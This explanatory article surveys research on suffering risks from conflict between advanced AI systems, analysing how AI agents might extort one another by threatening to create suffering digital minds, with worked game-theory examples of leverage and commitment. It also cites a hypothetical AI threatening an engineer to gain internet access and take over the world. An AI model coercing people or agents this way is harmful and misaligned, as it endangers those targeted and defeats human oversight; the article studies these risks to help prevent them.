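# Conflict between AI systems as a source of astronomical suffering

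## Suffering risks, threats and conflict: the background

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. People who study s-risks look mostly at the long-term future, when AI systems far more capable than humans might control large resources on Earth and beyond. Conflict could cause such suffering if, for example, two powerful AI systems with different goals fail to settle a dispute and one carries out a threat to create something the other badly wants to prevent. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that works on worst-case outcomes of advanced AI, thinks such threats may be among the largest sources of future suffering. Other researchers doubt that capable systems would fight at all, or worry more about accidents and cruelty.

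### What counts as a suffering risk

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor objected that this definition groups an empty universe together with a universe full of misery. They defined suffering risks (s-risks) separately, as events that would cause suffering "on an astronomical scale", an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Their last edit of the essay, in August 2019, instead defines s-risks as risks of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where significant means "significant relative to expected future suffering".

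The change affects which futures count as s-risks. The 2016 wording compares future suffering with the suffering in Earth's past. By that standard, a civilisation that settled a million planets, each about as pleasant as Earth is today, would easily qualify, though many people would call such a future acceptable or even good. Under the later wording, the suffering has to be significant relative to what one expects the future to contain anyway. The drawback is that the threshold depends on the forecaster, so an event that an optimist counts as an s-risk may be what a pessimist already expects. Althaus and Gloor also limit the comparison to suffering that somebody could still influence, since suffering that nobody can influence might be far greater. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson 2025) still explains the concept with a version of the older wording.

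Under either wording, an s-risk need not be an existential risk. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. Although there would be only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, and humanity's potential would be more or less intact, they count the event as an s-risk because the number of victims is so large.

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts the possible causes of s-risks by whether anyone intends harm. Incidental s-risks are by-products of some other aim. For example, an AI system might run vast numbers of detailed simulations to learn about human psychology, and the simulated people might be able to suffer. Baumann models this kind on factory farming, which is not itself an s-risk because he requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's. In an agential s-risk, someone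 causes the harm on purpose. For example, one side in an escalating war might threaten to bring about a worst-case outcome to make the other side yield, and then carry out the threat. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. An example would be animals on many planets living with hunger, disease and predation as wild animals on Earth do, though Baumann would call this incidental if human settlers had brought the animals there. He worries least about natural s-risks because astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere. He presents all his examples as informed guesses and accepts that causes nobody has thought of could matter more than all of them.

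Threats fit a little awkwardly in the agential group, because a party that carries one out need not want anyone to suffer. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni still includes conflict between AI systems in this group, because such systems may create suffering as a tactic even if none of them values harm for its own sake. "Intentional" suffering therefore has to include suffering caused as a means to something else, so the rarity of sadists is not an argument against agential s-risks as a whole.

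### Why the future could hold far more suffering than the present

New technology has multiplied suffering before. People have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and DiGiovanni puts the figure for 2020 at about 70 billion. The claim that future technology could cause suffering on a cosmic scale requires further assumptions.

Some of them concern digital minds, which are minds that run on a computer, whether copied from a human brain (an upload), simulated or designed from scratch. Software is easy to copy, so anyone with enough hardware could create enormous numbers of such minds. Knutsson regards this ability to create new beings as a basic risk factor, because with a fixed population the total suffering would stay comparatively limited, even if lives were horrible and very long. The argument assumes that a program can suffer, which some theories of consciousness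 allow and many philosophers dispute. It also assumes that somebody would have a reason to run minds that suffer. DiGiovanni grants that mass suffering as a by-product of digital labour is unlikely if designers can easily build workers that feel no pain. Being able to build such workers would not prevent suffering that someone inflicts deliberately as part of a threat.

Space settlement would supply the matter and energy for suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, notes that the observable universe has more stars than Earth has grains of sand. Althaus and Gloor argue that almost any ambitious goal gives a powerful AI system a reason to expand, because expansion brings resources, and that even a small share of those resources could involve an enormous amount of suffering. All of this assumes that interstellar travel is feasible and that some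 civilisation or machine from Earth lasts long enough to attempt it. Baumann points out that the expansion of the universe also limits how much of it anyone can ever reach.

Another concern is how long the suffering could last. Human societies revise their values, and cruel practices sometimes end. DiGiovanni is concerned with what some philosophers call persistent states, which last a very long time once they begin. An AI system that pursues a goal for its own sake has a reason to keep that goal unchanged, because a later version with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. If one such system also beat its rivals and shut humans out of its decisions, its goals could shape everything that followed. For this to happen, an advanced AI would need stable goals, the technical means to protect them, and a decisive victory over its rivals. A world of many evenly matched systems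 might not lock in any goals, but it would also have the most occasions for conflict between them.

Even if all these assumptions hold, a huge future could still be a happy one. Althaus and Gloor accept that, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, the future probably contains more happiness than suffering in expectation. But they reject the confidence of some members of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good), who had told them privately that the ratio was about a million to one. DiGiovanni lists reasons to think s-risks very improbable, including the lack of any direct evidence for them and the fact that most agents would rather use the future for things other than creating suffering. The standard reply is that s-risks could arise in many separate ways, so the chance that at least one occurs may be fairly high even if each is unlikely.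 The arithmetic is correct, but the combined probability is only worth worrying about if the individual probabilities are not too small, and nobody has measured them.

How much an s-risk should weigh against the good that a large future might contain is a moral question. Classical utilitarians count happiness and suffering alike, so for them the prospect of an immense flourishing civilisation can outweigh a small chance of disaster. Suffering-focused views give extra weight to preventing suffering. On the milder versions, a big enough gain in happiness can still make up for more suffering, while on the "lexical" versions no amount of happiness can make up for the worst kinds. Critics object that anyone who simply adds up suffering must prefer seven billion people under torture to a sufficiently vast population in lifelong bliss who each feel a single pinprick. A principle called the Asymmetry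 holds that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral, and someone can accept it without ranking suffering above the happiness of people who already exist. Knutsson argues from the ethics of risk that it is especially wrong to expose someone to a risk of extreme suffering, without consent, for the sake of a benefit that relieves nothing bad. In practice, the answer often depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. Someone who thinks it takes 100 units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering should, on Althaus and Gloor's reasoning, welcome efforts to prevent human extinction only if they expect the future to hold more than 100 times as much happiness as suffering. For people who cannot decide between these views, DiGiovanni observes that severe suffering is bad on nearly all of them, while they disagree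 about what is good, which favours prevention. The usual counterargument is that humanity must survive in order to find out which view is right.

### Threats, deterrence and commitment

The vocabulary of conflict is easier to learn from a dispute on a small scale. A food blogger tells the owner of a restaurant that he will publish a damning, invented review unless she gives him and his friends a free dinner. This is a threat. The blogger (the coercer) declares that he will harm the owner (the target) unless she complies, and he has no other wish to write the review, since inventing it takes an evening and puts his reputation at risk. It is also extortion, because he uses the threat to get something out of her. The owner answers that if he publishes, she will sue. Her answer is deterrence: a threat meant to stop someone from acting, where extortion is meant to make someone hand something over.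 She would rather not carry it out either, because the lawsuit would cost her more than she could win. (If suing would pay, she would merely be warning him of what she was going to do anyway.)

Neither gives way, so he publishes and she sues. Both are now executed threats, meaning threats whose harm the coercer has carried out. She loses customers, he pays lawyers, and both would have been better off if she had cooked the dinner or he had left without it. This is a costly conflict, an outcome worse for every party than some other outcome they could have reached.

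Some invented figures, which ignore the lawsuit, show why he might not publish once she has refused. The dinner costs her £300 and is worth £300 to him. The review would cost her £3,000 in lost custom and cost him £50 in effort and risk. Publishing after a refusal would gain him nothing and cost him £50, so if she knows that he will decide at that point, she can expect him to drop the matter. She has reason to pay only if she thinks the chance of publication is above one in ten, since her expected loss from refusing would then exceed £300.

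To get her over that line, the blogger needs a credible commitment, which means binding himself to a future action that others have good reason to believe he will take. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a paper for the RAND Corporation, describes four ways to make a threat plausible. First, the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, as the blogger would if he set the review to go live at midnight and gave a friend the only password. Second, he can put up a forfeit, such as by signing a contract to pay a rival £500 if he fails to publish, so that publishing, which costs him £50, becomes the cheaper option. Third, he can leave the victim unsure what would be rational for him to do. Fourth, he can seem irrational, or actually be irrational.

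A binding commitment that makes a threat work also makes it dangerous. Suppose the owner publicly swore never to pay extortionists before she heard about the midnight timer. Her commitment and the blogger's are now incompatible, so the review appears even though neither of them wants it, and it costs her £3,000 and him £50. If he had been free to change his mind, he would have dropped the threat. This problem could be worse for AI systems if one program can inspect another's code and confirm that it is bound by its commitment.

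In this story the harm falls on the owner's income. Suppose instead that the blogger learns she feeds the neighbourhood's stray cats, and threatens to hurt them. This is a value-targeted threat, aimed at what she most wants to prevent rather than at her resources. If she refuses and he carries it out, the cats suffer even though they have no part in the dispute. Althaus and Gloor describe the same structure on a larger scale, where an uncompassionate faction could use the prospect of terrible states of affairs to extort a compassionate one.

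### Where the idea came from

Althaus and Gloor credit Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term s-risk in his 2013 essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*. The essay argues that space colonisation would probably increase total suffering, according to the summary in *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's catalogue of this early work. Because many people care about humanity's spread into space, Tomasik wanted those who care about suffering to help make such a future less bad if it comes, rather than try to block it. Other essays in the catalogue address conflict more directly. They argue that a future without compromise between different values could be many times worse than one with it, and that an arms race to build AI could lead to hostility and errors of judgement.

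This work came from the Foundational Research Institute. In *S-risks*, a talk he gave in Boston in 2017, Max Daniel described the institute as a group focused mainly on reducing s-risks. In December of that year, Sotala and Gloor (2017) took the argument into an academic journal, *Informatica*, with *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. They claimed that s-risks are comparable to human extinction in both severity and probability.

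In February 2018, Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* called threats between agents, whether made for extortion or in an escalating conflict, an important form of agential s-risk. Baumann proposed that designers give an AI system an additional, harmless "surrogate goal", in the hope that coercers would aim their threats at that goal and that carrying out a threat would then hurt nobody.

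The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is the institute's successor. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, CLR concentrates on s-risks from AI, while the Center for Reducing Suffering, which published Baumann's typology, works on the ethics and on practical approaches. These authors belong to a small circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Knutsson, for example, whose paper is one of the few recent academic treatments, is affiliated with both the Center for Reducing Suffering and Stockholm University. CLR's 2020 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, still influences its priorities, according to its *Research* page. The influence is strongest in its work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies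 were. In 2026 CLR published plans to continue that work in 2027.

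## The case that executed threats are a leading source of suffering

In its 2020 research agenda, CLR claimed that strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by people with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Expected suffering is the amount of suffering an outcome would cause, multiplied by its probability. An event with one chance in a thousand of causing a million units of suffering contributes 1,000 units, ten times as much as an event that is certain to cause 100. CLR could therefore be right even if nobody ever carries out a threat on a cosmic scale.

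The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) based its concern partly on history. Strategic threats have endangered civilisation before, most obviously during the Cold War, and CLR thought that advanced AI could greatly increase the harm at stake. It also thought that AI systems might make more credible commitments than humans can, which would help them both keep contracts and make threats. In a statement about its work on multi-agent systems, CLR said that several kinds of deliberately caused suffering are among the largest s-risks in expectation, and that designing AI systems to be more cooperative is one of the most promising remedies. CLR has since changed its emphasis. These arguments rely on reasoning about incentives because there are no past cases on this scale.

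### The links in the argument

The argument needs five things to be true, each of them given the ones before it.

1. Several powerful agents with different goals exist at the same time. This fails if one system gets so far ahead that it has no rivals left to bargain with, or if all the powerful systems end up wanting much the same things.
2. At least one of these agents cares about the welfare of others. This fails if every powerful agent is indifferent to suffering, because a threat to create it would then move nobody (though conflict might cause suffering in other ways).
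3. Threatening suffering pays better than threatening anything else. This fails if suffering is expensive to create, if the target can hit back hard, or if the target has nothing the coercer wants.
4. Coercers carry out some of their threats. This fails if targets always pay, if coercers always back down after a refusal, or if coercers foresee the refusal and never make the threat.
5. The harm is vast or lasting. This fails if digital minds cannot suffer, if coercers spend very little on punishment, or if the punishment ends soon after the dispute does.

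Moderate doubts about each link make the whole chain much less likely. Someone who gives every link an 80% chance should give the whole chain about 33%, and someone who gives every link 50% should give it about 3%. Even 3% might be enough for CLR's purposes, since the resulting suffering could be so large, unless some other cause could produce as much suffering with a higher probability.

The number of threats also matters. If powerful agents made a thousand threats, and each had an independent 1% chance of being executed, at least one execution would be almost certain. Assuming independence favors the argument, though. If most AI systems descend from a few designs and bargain in the same way, they might all settle their disputes or all fail to.

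### Why a coercer would threaten suffering

Suppose one AI system runs a large settlement and wants all sentient beings to live well. A second system is indifferent to anyone's welfare and wants some of the first system's matter and energy for its own project.

An AI system could start with ordinary bargaining, offering a trade and threatening to walk away. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes trade talks as a series of such threats from both sides. A threat becomes extortion only if carrying it out would leave the victim worse off than if the extorter had done nothing. Walking away isn't extortion, because it leaves the other side where it began.

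So the second system needs a way to hurt the first. Attacking the settlement's property is a limited option because the owner will defend it, the damage cannot exceed what the owner has, and the coercer may want the property intact. The coercer does better to threaten the outcome its target most wants to prevent. For an agent that cares about welfare, that outcome is suffering, wherever it happens. The coercer can create new minds on its own computers and make them suffer, without getting past the target's defences. It can also keep adding victims, each of whom makes the outcome worse by the target's values. An agent that cared only about itself would be indifferent to them. Since the coercer does not care about welfare, it loses only the resources it uses.

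In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay on how good the long-term future is likely to be, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill give an example much like the blogger's threat to the stray cats. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob, who cares about them, hands over resources. She could instead threaten to destroy something good or stop producing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill write in a footnote that they worry less about this kind of threat, because threatening to cause a specific harm generally gives more leverage for the same personal sacrifice.

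Leverage here is the disvalue to the target per unit of resources the coercer uses. Suppose the coercer can use one unit either to destroy property that the target values at 3 or to create suffering that the target values at minus 50. The leverage is 3 for the first threat and 50 for the second. Suppose also that the target owns 300 units of resources and values each unit it keeps at 1. These invented numbers illustrate how much more a value-targeted threat could extract.

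| | Destroying property | Creating suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 3 | 50 |
| Most the target would pay to avert one unit's worth of harm, if sure the coercer would act | 3 | 50 |
| Most it would pay if it thought the chance was 10% | 0.3 | 5 |
| Units the coercer must threaten to spend to extract all 300, if the target is sure | 100 | 6 |

A coercer loses one unit by executing either threat. At 10% credibility, a coercer who threatens property risks that unit to gain at most 0.3, while one who threatens suffering could gain up to 5. High leverage therefore lets a coercer profit from threats that the target mostly disbelieves.

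The amounts in the table depend on what the target could do with its own resources. If the target would turn each unit into happiness it values at 50, it would give up at most one unit to prevent suffering it values at minus 50. That is no more than the coercer would need to carry out the threat. To protect the property, the target would give up only 0.06 units. Threatening suffering is still about 17 times as effective as threatening property, but neither threat looks worth making. If this target counted suffering a hundred times as heavily as happiness, it would value the same suffering at minus 5,000 and give up as many as 100 units to prevent it. The agents most exposed to such threats are therefore those that care far more about preventing suffering than about anything they could build.

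Leverage alone does not cause suffering, and more of it gives the target more reason to comply. Greedy demands make refusal more likely. A demand for 45 units against a harm of 50 leaves the target close to indifferent, so a coercer that slightly overestimates how much the target minds suffering will get a refusal. The coercer can only estimate this, which is also why Ellsberg treated the payoffs in blackmail as subjective. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, DiGiovanni grants that AI systems would have an incentive to avoid an outcome that is worse for all of them, but he expects the known causes of conflict between rational humans to apply to them too.

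### When extortion pays

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann tries to work out in general when extortion is attractive. In his example, another Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Baumann labels the possible outcomes a if the target pays, b if nothing happens, and c if the target refuses and the coercer carries out the threat. The subscript 1 marks the coercer's utility and 2 the target's. He then compares three ratios.

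| What the ratio compares | Formula | Alice and Bob | Extortion works well only if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coercer's gain from success with its loss from executing the threat (r₁) | (a₁ − b₁) / (b₁ − c₁) | 1,000 / 500 = 2 | above 1 |
| The target's loss from paying with its further loss from refusing (r₂) | (b₂ − a₂) / (a₂ − c₂) | 1,000 / 9,000 ≈ 0.11 | below 1 |
| The harm to the target with the cost to the coercer (t) | (b₂ − c₂) / (b₁ − c₁) | 10,000 / 500 = 20 | above 1 |

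The last of these, which Baumann calls the threat ratio, is leverage measured in utility. He thinks all three have to favour the coercer. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, r₁ would fall to 0.2 and she would be risking too much for $1,000. If she demanded $9,000, r₂ would rise to 9 and Bob would have little left to lose by refusing. If the button wiped out all of Alice's money too, t would be 1 and Bob would find it hard to believe she would press it. Baumann offers the thresholds as heuristics and does not derive them. Taken literally, the condition on r₂ means that a coercer should demand less than half of the harm it threatens. In the earlier example, that limit is 25 units for suffering and 1.5 for property.

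Baumann also considers a coercer who can choose how large a threat to make. A larger threat gives the target more reason to give in, but it takes more resources to carry out, and the threat ratio stays the same. He concludes that coercers would not necessarily choose arbitrarily large threats. With a leverage of 50, a coercer needs to threaten to spend only 2% of what it demands. Carrying out that threat would cause a small amount of suffering in a dispute over one power station, but could cause an astronomical amount in a dispute over a galaxy. The argument therefore depends on very large stakes, and does not require coercers to make larger threats than they need.

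In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann considers factors that a simple payoff table leaves out, including reputation. If a government pays terrorists $1 million to release an American journalist, it also encourages other groups to take hostages. Baumann thinks refusing can therefore make sense even if the government values the journalist's life at far more than the ransom. Carrying out a threat makes a coercer's next threat more believable, but it also frightens off people who might have traded with the coercer. Baumann guesses that the harm to the coercer is usually greater than the benefit, though he is far from sure.

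Another factor is whether the target can retaliate. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost her $2,500 and him $11,000. Her r₁ drops from 2 to 0.4, well below Baumann's threshold, and the threat ratio drops from 20 to 4.4. Baumann suspects that the danger of retaliation, including prosecution, is one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare today. An altruistic AI system would be at a disadvantage against one that is indifferent to suffering. It could not threaten suffering in return, because its opponent would not care, so it would have to threaten its opponent's resources, where it probably has much less leverage.

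Baumann is less certain how well the two sides can predict each other. If each could read the other's source code, the coercer might see that the target will refuse and make no threat. Or the coercer might commit itself first, and the target might see this and give in. He finds no obvious solution. He also reports an argument that the side that is worse at prediction could have the advantage, since its opponent can verify its commitments and has to adapt to them. Commitment is especially difficult when the coercer can act only long after the dispute is over. In one of his scenarios, an AI system orders an engineer called Bob to connect it to the internet and threatens to kill him if it later takes over the world without his help. Once it has taken over, it would no longer have a reason to punish him.

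Third parties can make threats more or less attractive. A coercer has little to gain in a population that never gives in and quickly punishes extortion. Baumann also notes that a threat against values many agents share could provoke all of them. This makes threats of suffering in particular less attractive, since many people dislike suffering and might object to its creation even when someone else is the target. The danger is greatest where most powerful agents are indifferent to suffering and only a few care about it. It could also grow if several coercers threatened the same target and tried to outdo one another, because no target could satisfy them all. Baumann doubts that such "threat auctions" would work well, since a target with many potential coercers has a strong reason to adopt a policy of never giving in.

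Potential targets also have time to prepare. They can form alliances against extortionists, hide what they care about, or hold their wealth in forms that a coercer cannot use, such as knowledge. Because extortion destroys value overall, Baumann expects the average agent to favour measures against it if that agent does not know whether it will be a coercer or a target. But each agent would rather leave the work and expense to others. Baumann's essay is mostly about extortion, but he considers threats of retaliation comparably worrying, and many agents who condemn extortion would still think retaliation legitimate.

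### How threats could cancel the gains from trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill arrive at the subject of threats by asking whether groups with different values could still get most of what they want by trading. They doubt that most people in the future will agree on what is good, even with superintelligent advisers. If most people want a pleasant, fairly conventional civilisation and a minority wants as much happiness in the universe as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Each side would consider the result close to ideal. Similarly, a minority that cared about digital minds could offer an indifferent majority something in return for treating them well, if good treatment took few resources. AI systems could help by drafting contracts that nobody can break and by searching for bargains that people would miss.

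Trade of this kind can work only because people value different things, and those same differences make threats possible. If one group cares a lot about digital minds being treated well and another doesn't care at all, the second group can offer to treat them well in exchange for something it wants, or threaten to mistreat them unless it gets its way. Both sides consider the world better after a trade, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the target of a threat will probably consider the world worse than if the threatener had never existed, whether or not the target gives in.

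The footnotes to the Forethought essay work through an example in which executed threats use up 1% of all resources, a figure meant as an illustration and not a forecast. If bad things and good things weigh equally, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value, even when the threats are of the worst kind. It loses one point because those resources no longer produce anything good, and another because they produce something equally bad. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the future is certain to be negative, because the other 99% of resources can add at most 99 points while the threats subtract 100. By the same arithmetic, a future would break even with about 2% of resources going to executed threats if bad things weighed 50 times as much as good ones, and with 50% if they weighed the same.

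Bad things could weigh more heavily than good things for several reasons. Some moral views give suffering extra weight. It may also be an empirical fact that the same resources can produce much more of something bad than of anything good that would make up for it. Or there may be a limit to how good the world can be but none to how bad. Forethought's essay considers the main types of moral view, assuming that executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources. A future close to the best possible remains likely on only one type, which limits how good things can get, lets good and bad offset each other within that limit, and does not count bad things very heavily. If a view instead adds up good and bad separately, with a limit on each, a rich civilisation with some executed threats would probably reach both limits and have a net value of zero at best. Without a limit on the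 bad side, the total would probably be negative. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure which view is right, but conclude that preventing executed threats deserves serious effort even if that means giving up other things of value.

They also describe how people with good values could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat is carried out, because such people may be less willing than others to make threats. Here their argument is broader than CLR's because it counts every kind of lost value. A future in which altruists have surrendered everything they own might contain very little suffering.

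An effective ban on threats would restore much of the optimism about trade. Baumann thinks that criminalizing extortion works reasonably well today. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more doubtful about the future, because existing laws against blackmail and duress do not cover every threat that destroys value, and it may be hard to define which threats to ban. For example, a man may legally tell a woman that he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if the thought of his sadness distresses her. An agent that could alter its own mind might deliberately make itself miserable and then make the same kind of demand on a much larger scale.

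Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay adds only limited independent support for CLR's claim. They say they have not looked into threats in depth, and the existing discussions they cite are CLR's agenda and Baumann's essay on surrogate goals. They attribute the shortage of published work partly to caution, since learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They do not estimate the probability that anyone would execute a threat on this scale. In his summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill calls threats one of three big challenges for a future built on compromise. His best guess is that the future, if humanity survives, will achieve 5–10% of its potential value in expectation. He thinks partial moral agreement and trade raise the figure comfortably above 1%, but only "when putting s-risks to the side", which he calls a big caveat.

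## The case that war itself would cause suffering, without threats

If an AI system expects to be at a rival's mercy within a year because the rival grows stronger every month, it might attack while it still can, without first making any demand. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by Goldstein, counts power shifts of this kind among the most likely causes of a war between AI systems and humans, and the same reasoning applies when both sides are AI systems. Any suffering would be a by-product of the fighting, which makes it incidental in Baumann's typology, and neither side would have to want suffering or use it as leverage.

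This argument rests on fewer assumptions than the one about threats, because it doesn't require any powerful agent to care about welfare or coercers to keep their word. But a coercer may have a reason to cause suffering, while a system that only wants to win a war has no reason to cause more than winning requires. Anyone making this argument therefore has to explain what would cause a great deal of suffering, and why it would continue after the war ended.

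### Hunger and disease in human wars

War kills many people who are far from the fighting. *Public health, conflict and human rights* lists overcrowding, malnutrition, dirty water, missed vaccinations and late treatment among the conditions that make disease more likely during war.

The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, ran five surveys of deaths in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where a war that began in 1998 formally ended in 2002. *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, by Coghlan, Ngoy and colleagues, reports on the last survey. Interviewers visited 14,000 households across all 11 provinces and asked about every birth and death between January 2006 and April 2007. From the answers, the researchers estimated 2.2 deaths per 1,000 people a month, compared with an average of 1.4 for sub-Saharan Africa, and counted the difference as excess deaths. Including the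 earlier surveys, they estimated 5.4 million excess deaths between August 1998 and April 2007.

Violence accounted for less than 10% of all deaths in the first four surveys and 0.4% in the fifth. Most deaths were from infections, malnutrition and complications of pregnancy and birth, and nearly half of the dead in the fifth survey were children. These percentages include deaths that would have happened in peacetime, so violence made up a larger share of excess deaths, though still only about 1% by the fifth survey's figures.

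The total number of excess deaths is much less certain than the pattern. Andrew Mack, who directed the Human Security Report Project at Simon Fraser University, told Voice of America (2010) that the first two surveys were unscientific and that the last one assumed too low a death rate before the war. Congo Research Group's *How many people really died in Congo* (2010) defends the IRC's usual baseline of 1.5, which was already higher than the 1.3 in Congo's 1984 census. Mack's project preferred 2.0, the rate for western Congo in 2000. With a baseline of 2.0, the fifth survey would show only a quarter as many excess deaths as it does with 1.4, and violence would make up about 4% of them. Violence also caused a much larger share of deaths in some places than the national average. *Violence against civilians and access to health care in North Kivu* found that it caused over 30% of deaths at two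 sites in the east, and cites a survey in Ituri where the figure was 67%.

In Gaza, most of the excess deaths were violent. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, surveyed 2,000 households around the start of 2025 and asked what had happened to everyone who lived in them on 6 October 2023, the day before the war began. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths and 8,540 non-violent deaths beyond the number expected in peacetime, so hunger, disease and other indirect causes accounted for about 10% of the excess. An earlier analysis had projected four non-violent deaths for every violent one. The estimate of non-violent deaths is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 4,540 to 12,500. Interviewers could not enter Gaza City, Rafah or the north, and relied on people who had fled those areas. Newser's *Gaza Deaths Exceed Health Ministry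 Estimate* notes that the count leaves out a period of famine.

The indirect share of deaths therefore ranges from a small minority to nearly all, so no fixed ratio could apply to a war between AI systems. Congo's war shows that the harm can continue after a peace agreement. Coghlan and colleagues estimate 5.4 million excess deaths, including 2.1 million after the war formally ended, though smaller conflicts continued in the east throughout that later period.

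A war between AI systems on Earth could badly harm humans, because both sides might attack power stations and networks that hospitals and farms also depend on. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin imagines a computer virus, released to retaliate against one country's banks, that spreads through connected AI systems into healthcare and defence and cuts off tens of millions of people from their money and essential services. Human armies sometimes spare cities and civilians because both sides have cities and civilians of their own to protect. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have neither, which would make such limits harder to agree on.

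But even if a war like this made all eight billion people on Earth miserable for decades, the suffering would be tiny compared with what s-risk researchers have in mind. A war would have to involve digital minds to approach that scale.

### Digital workers, soldiers and simulations

An AI system fighting a long war would need factories, mines, power plants and computers, and workers to run them. Tomasik argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that even a system with a goal as trivial as making paperclips would need many intelligent robots, which might be sentient. He also worries about "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program, such as agents that learn from reward and penalty, that resemble the pain systems in animal brains closely enough to suffer. He expects AI systems to use them widely if they are useful, because "profit and power may take precedence over pity". DiGiovanni,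 in the Center on Long-Term Risk guide, compares such workers to slaves. Except when punishing people, slaveholders mostly did not aim to cause suffering, but they allowed it because they gave no moral weight to the people they enslaved.

In a war, each side would want as many AI workers as its hardware could run, and would have little time to find out which designs suffer. AI soldiers might be worse off than workers if machines learn to avoid damage best through something like pain or fear. Either side could also restore a destroyed soldier from a copy and send it back into the same battle.

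None of this shows that pain would help anyone win. Exhausted and frightened humans work badly, and a system that could edit its workers' minds would have a military reason to remove exhaustion and fear. The outcome depends on whether the most productive digital minds are also ones that suffer, which nobody knows. War also destroys computers, including some that might have run suffering minds in peacetime, so it could reduce total suffering. If the war adds suffering, the winner could end it by switching off the workers and soldiers it no longer needs.

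Each side would also want to predict what its opponent will do. Tomasik's example is Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program plays out many possible continuations, partly at random, and picks a move that tends to end well. A military planner could do the same with battles, and might have to simulate the people in them in detail to get accurate results. If one decision required a million simulated battles with a thousand people in each, it would involve a billion simulated people. Each would exist only as long as the battle did, so the suffering would end when the planner stopped running simulations.

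Planners may not need that much detail. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking every molecule, and an AI system may be able to predict an army's movements without modelling what each soldier feels. If the opponent is an AI system that cannot suffer, even a perfect simulation of it would not suffer either. Tomasik expects better methods to replace tree search, but doubts that planning will ever work without some kind of simulation. The Sentience Institute also lists astronomical suffering as a possible risk of large social simulations, meaning ones that model at least tens of thousands of interacting minds.

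Simulations could continue long after the war. DiGiovanni suggests that a civilisation might simulate the evolution of life on other planets to predict what other civilisations are like and avoid harmful encounters with them. Each simulation could contain many generations of suffering animals, and helping the animals would make its predictions less accurate. Unlike simulated hostages, these animals would be useful to their creator even if no opponent knew about them.

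Competition could also lead an AI system to drop protections it would otherwise give its workers. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann warns that an arms race creates incentives to neglect safety for the sake of faster development. It may create similar incentives to neglect welfare. Suppose that preventing workers' pain reduces output by 2%. A system that does this while its rival does not will slowly fall behind, and in a close war it may decide to stop protecting them. It could restore the protections after a victory, unless it still feared new rivals. This mechanism applies only to systems with some concern for their workers' welfare.

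Work on competitive pressure has mostly looked at states racing to build AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligence would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. It describes the states as facing a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would do better by racing whatever the other did. Two AI systems that both wanted to protect their workers could be in a similar position to the states, since neither would gain an advantage if both gave up the 2%. But they would have to inspect each other's workforces during a war, when both have good reasons to hide them.

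### How much a war would add, and what would outlast it

The amount of suffering depends on how many minds suffer and for how long. In the table, a mind-year is one mind suffering for one year. All the cases are invented.

| Case | Minds that suffer | Years | Mind-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A war makes everyone on Earth miserable | 8 billion | 10 | 8 × 10^10 |
| A war economy runs on suffering digital workers | 1 trillion | 10 | 10^13 |
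| The victor keeps 1% of those workers | 10 billion | 100 million | 10^18 |
| A far larger war economy runs on suffering digital workers | 10^25 | 1 | 10^25 |

If digital minds were as energy-efficient as human brains, which use about 20 watts each, a trillion of them would need roughly as much power as humanity uses today. If 1% of them kept suffering for 100 million years, the total would be 100,000 times the suffering caused by the war. That is still ten million times less than in the last case, which has 10^25 victims. Althaus and Gloor use the same number of unhappy beings in their example of an s-risk in a Center on Long-Term Risk essay. Running 10^25 minds would take about half the Sun's entire output, so a short war could be an s-risk by itself only if the two sides already controlled energy on that scale. For a smaller war to be an s-risk, it would have to leave behind a state that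 lasted and grew.

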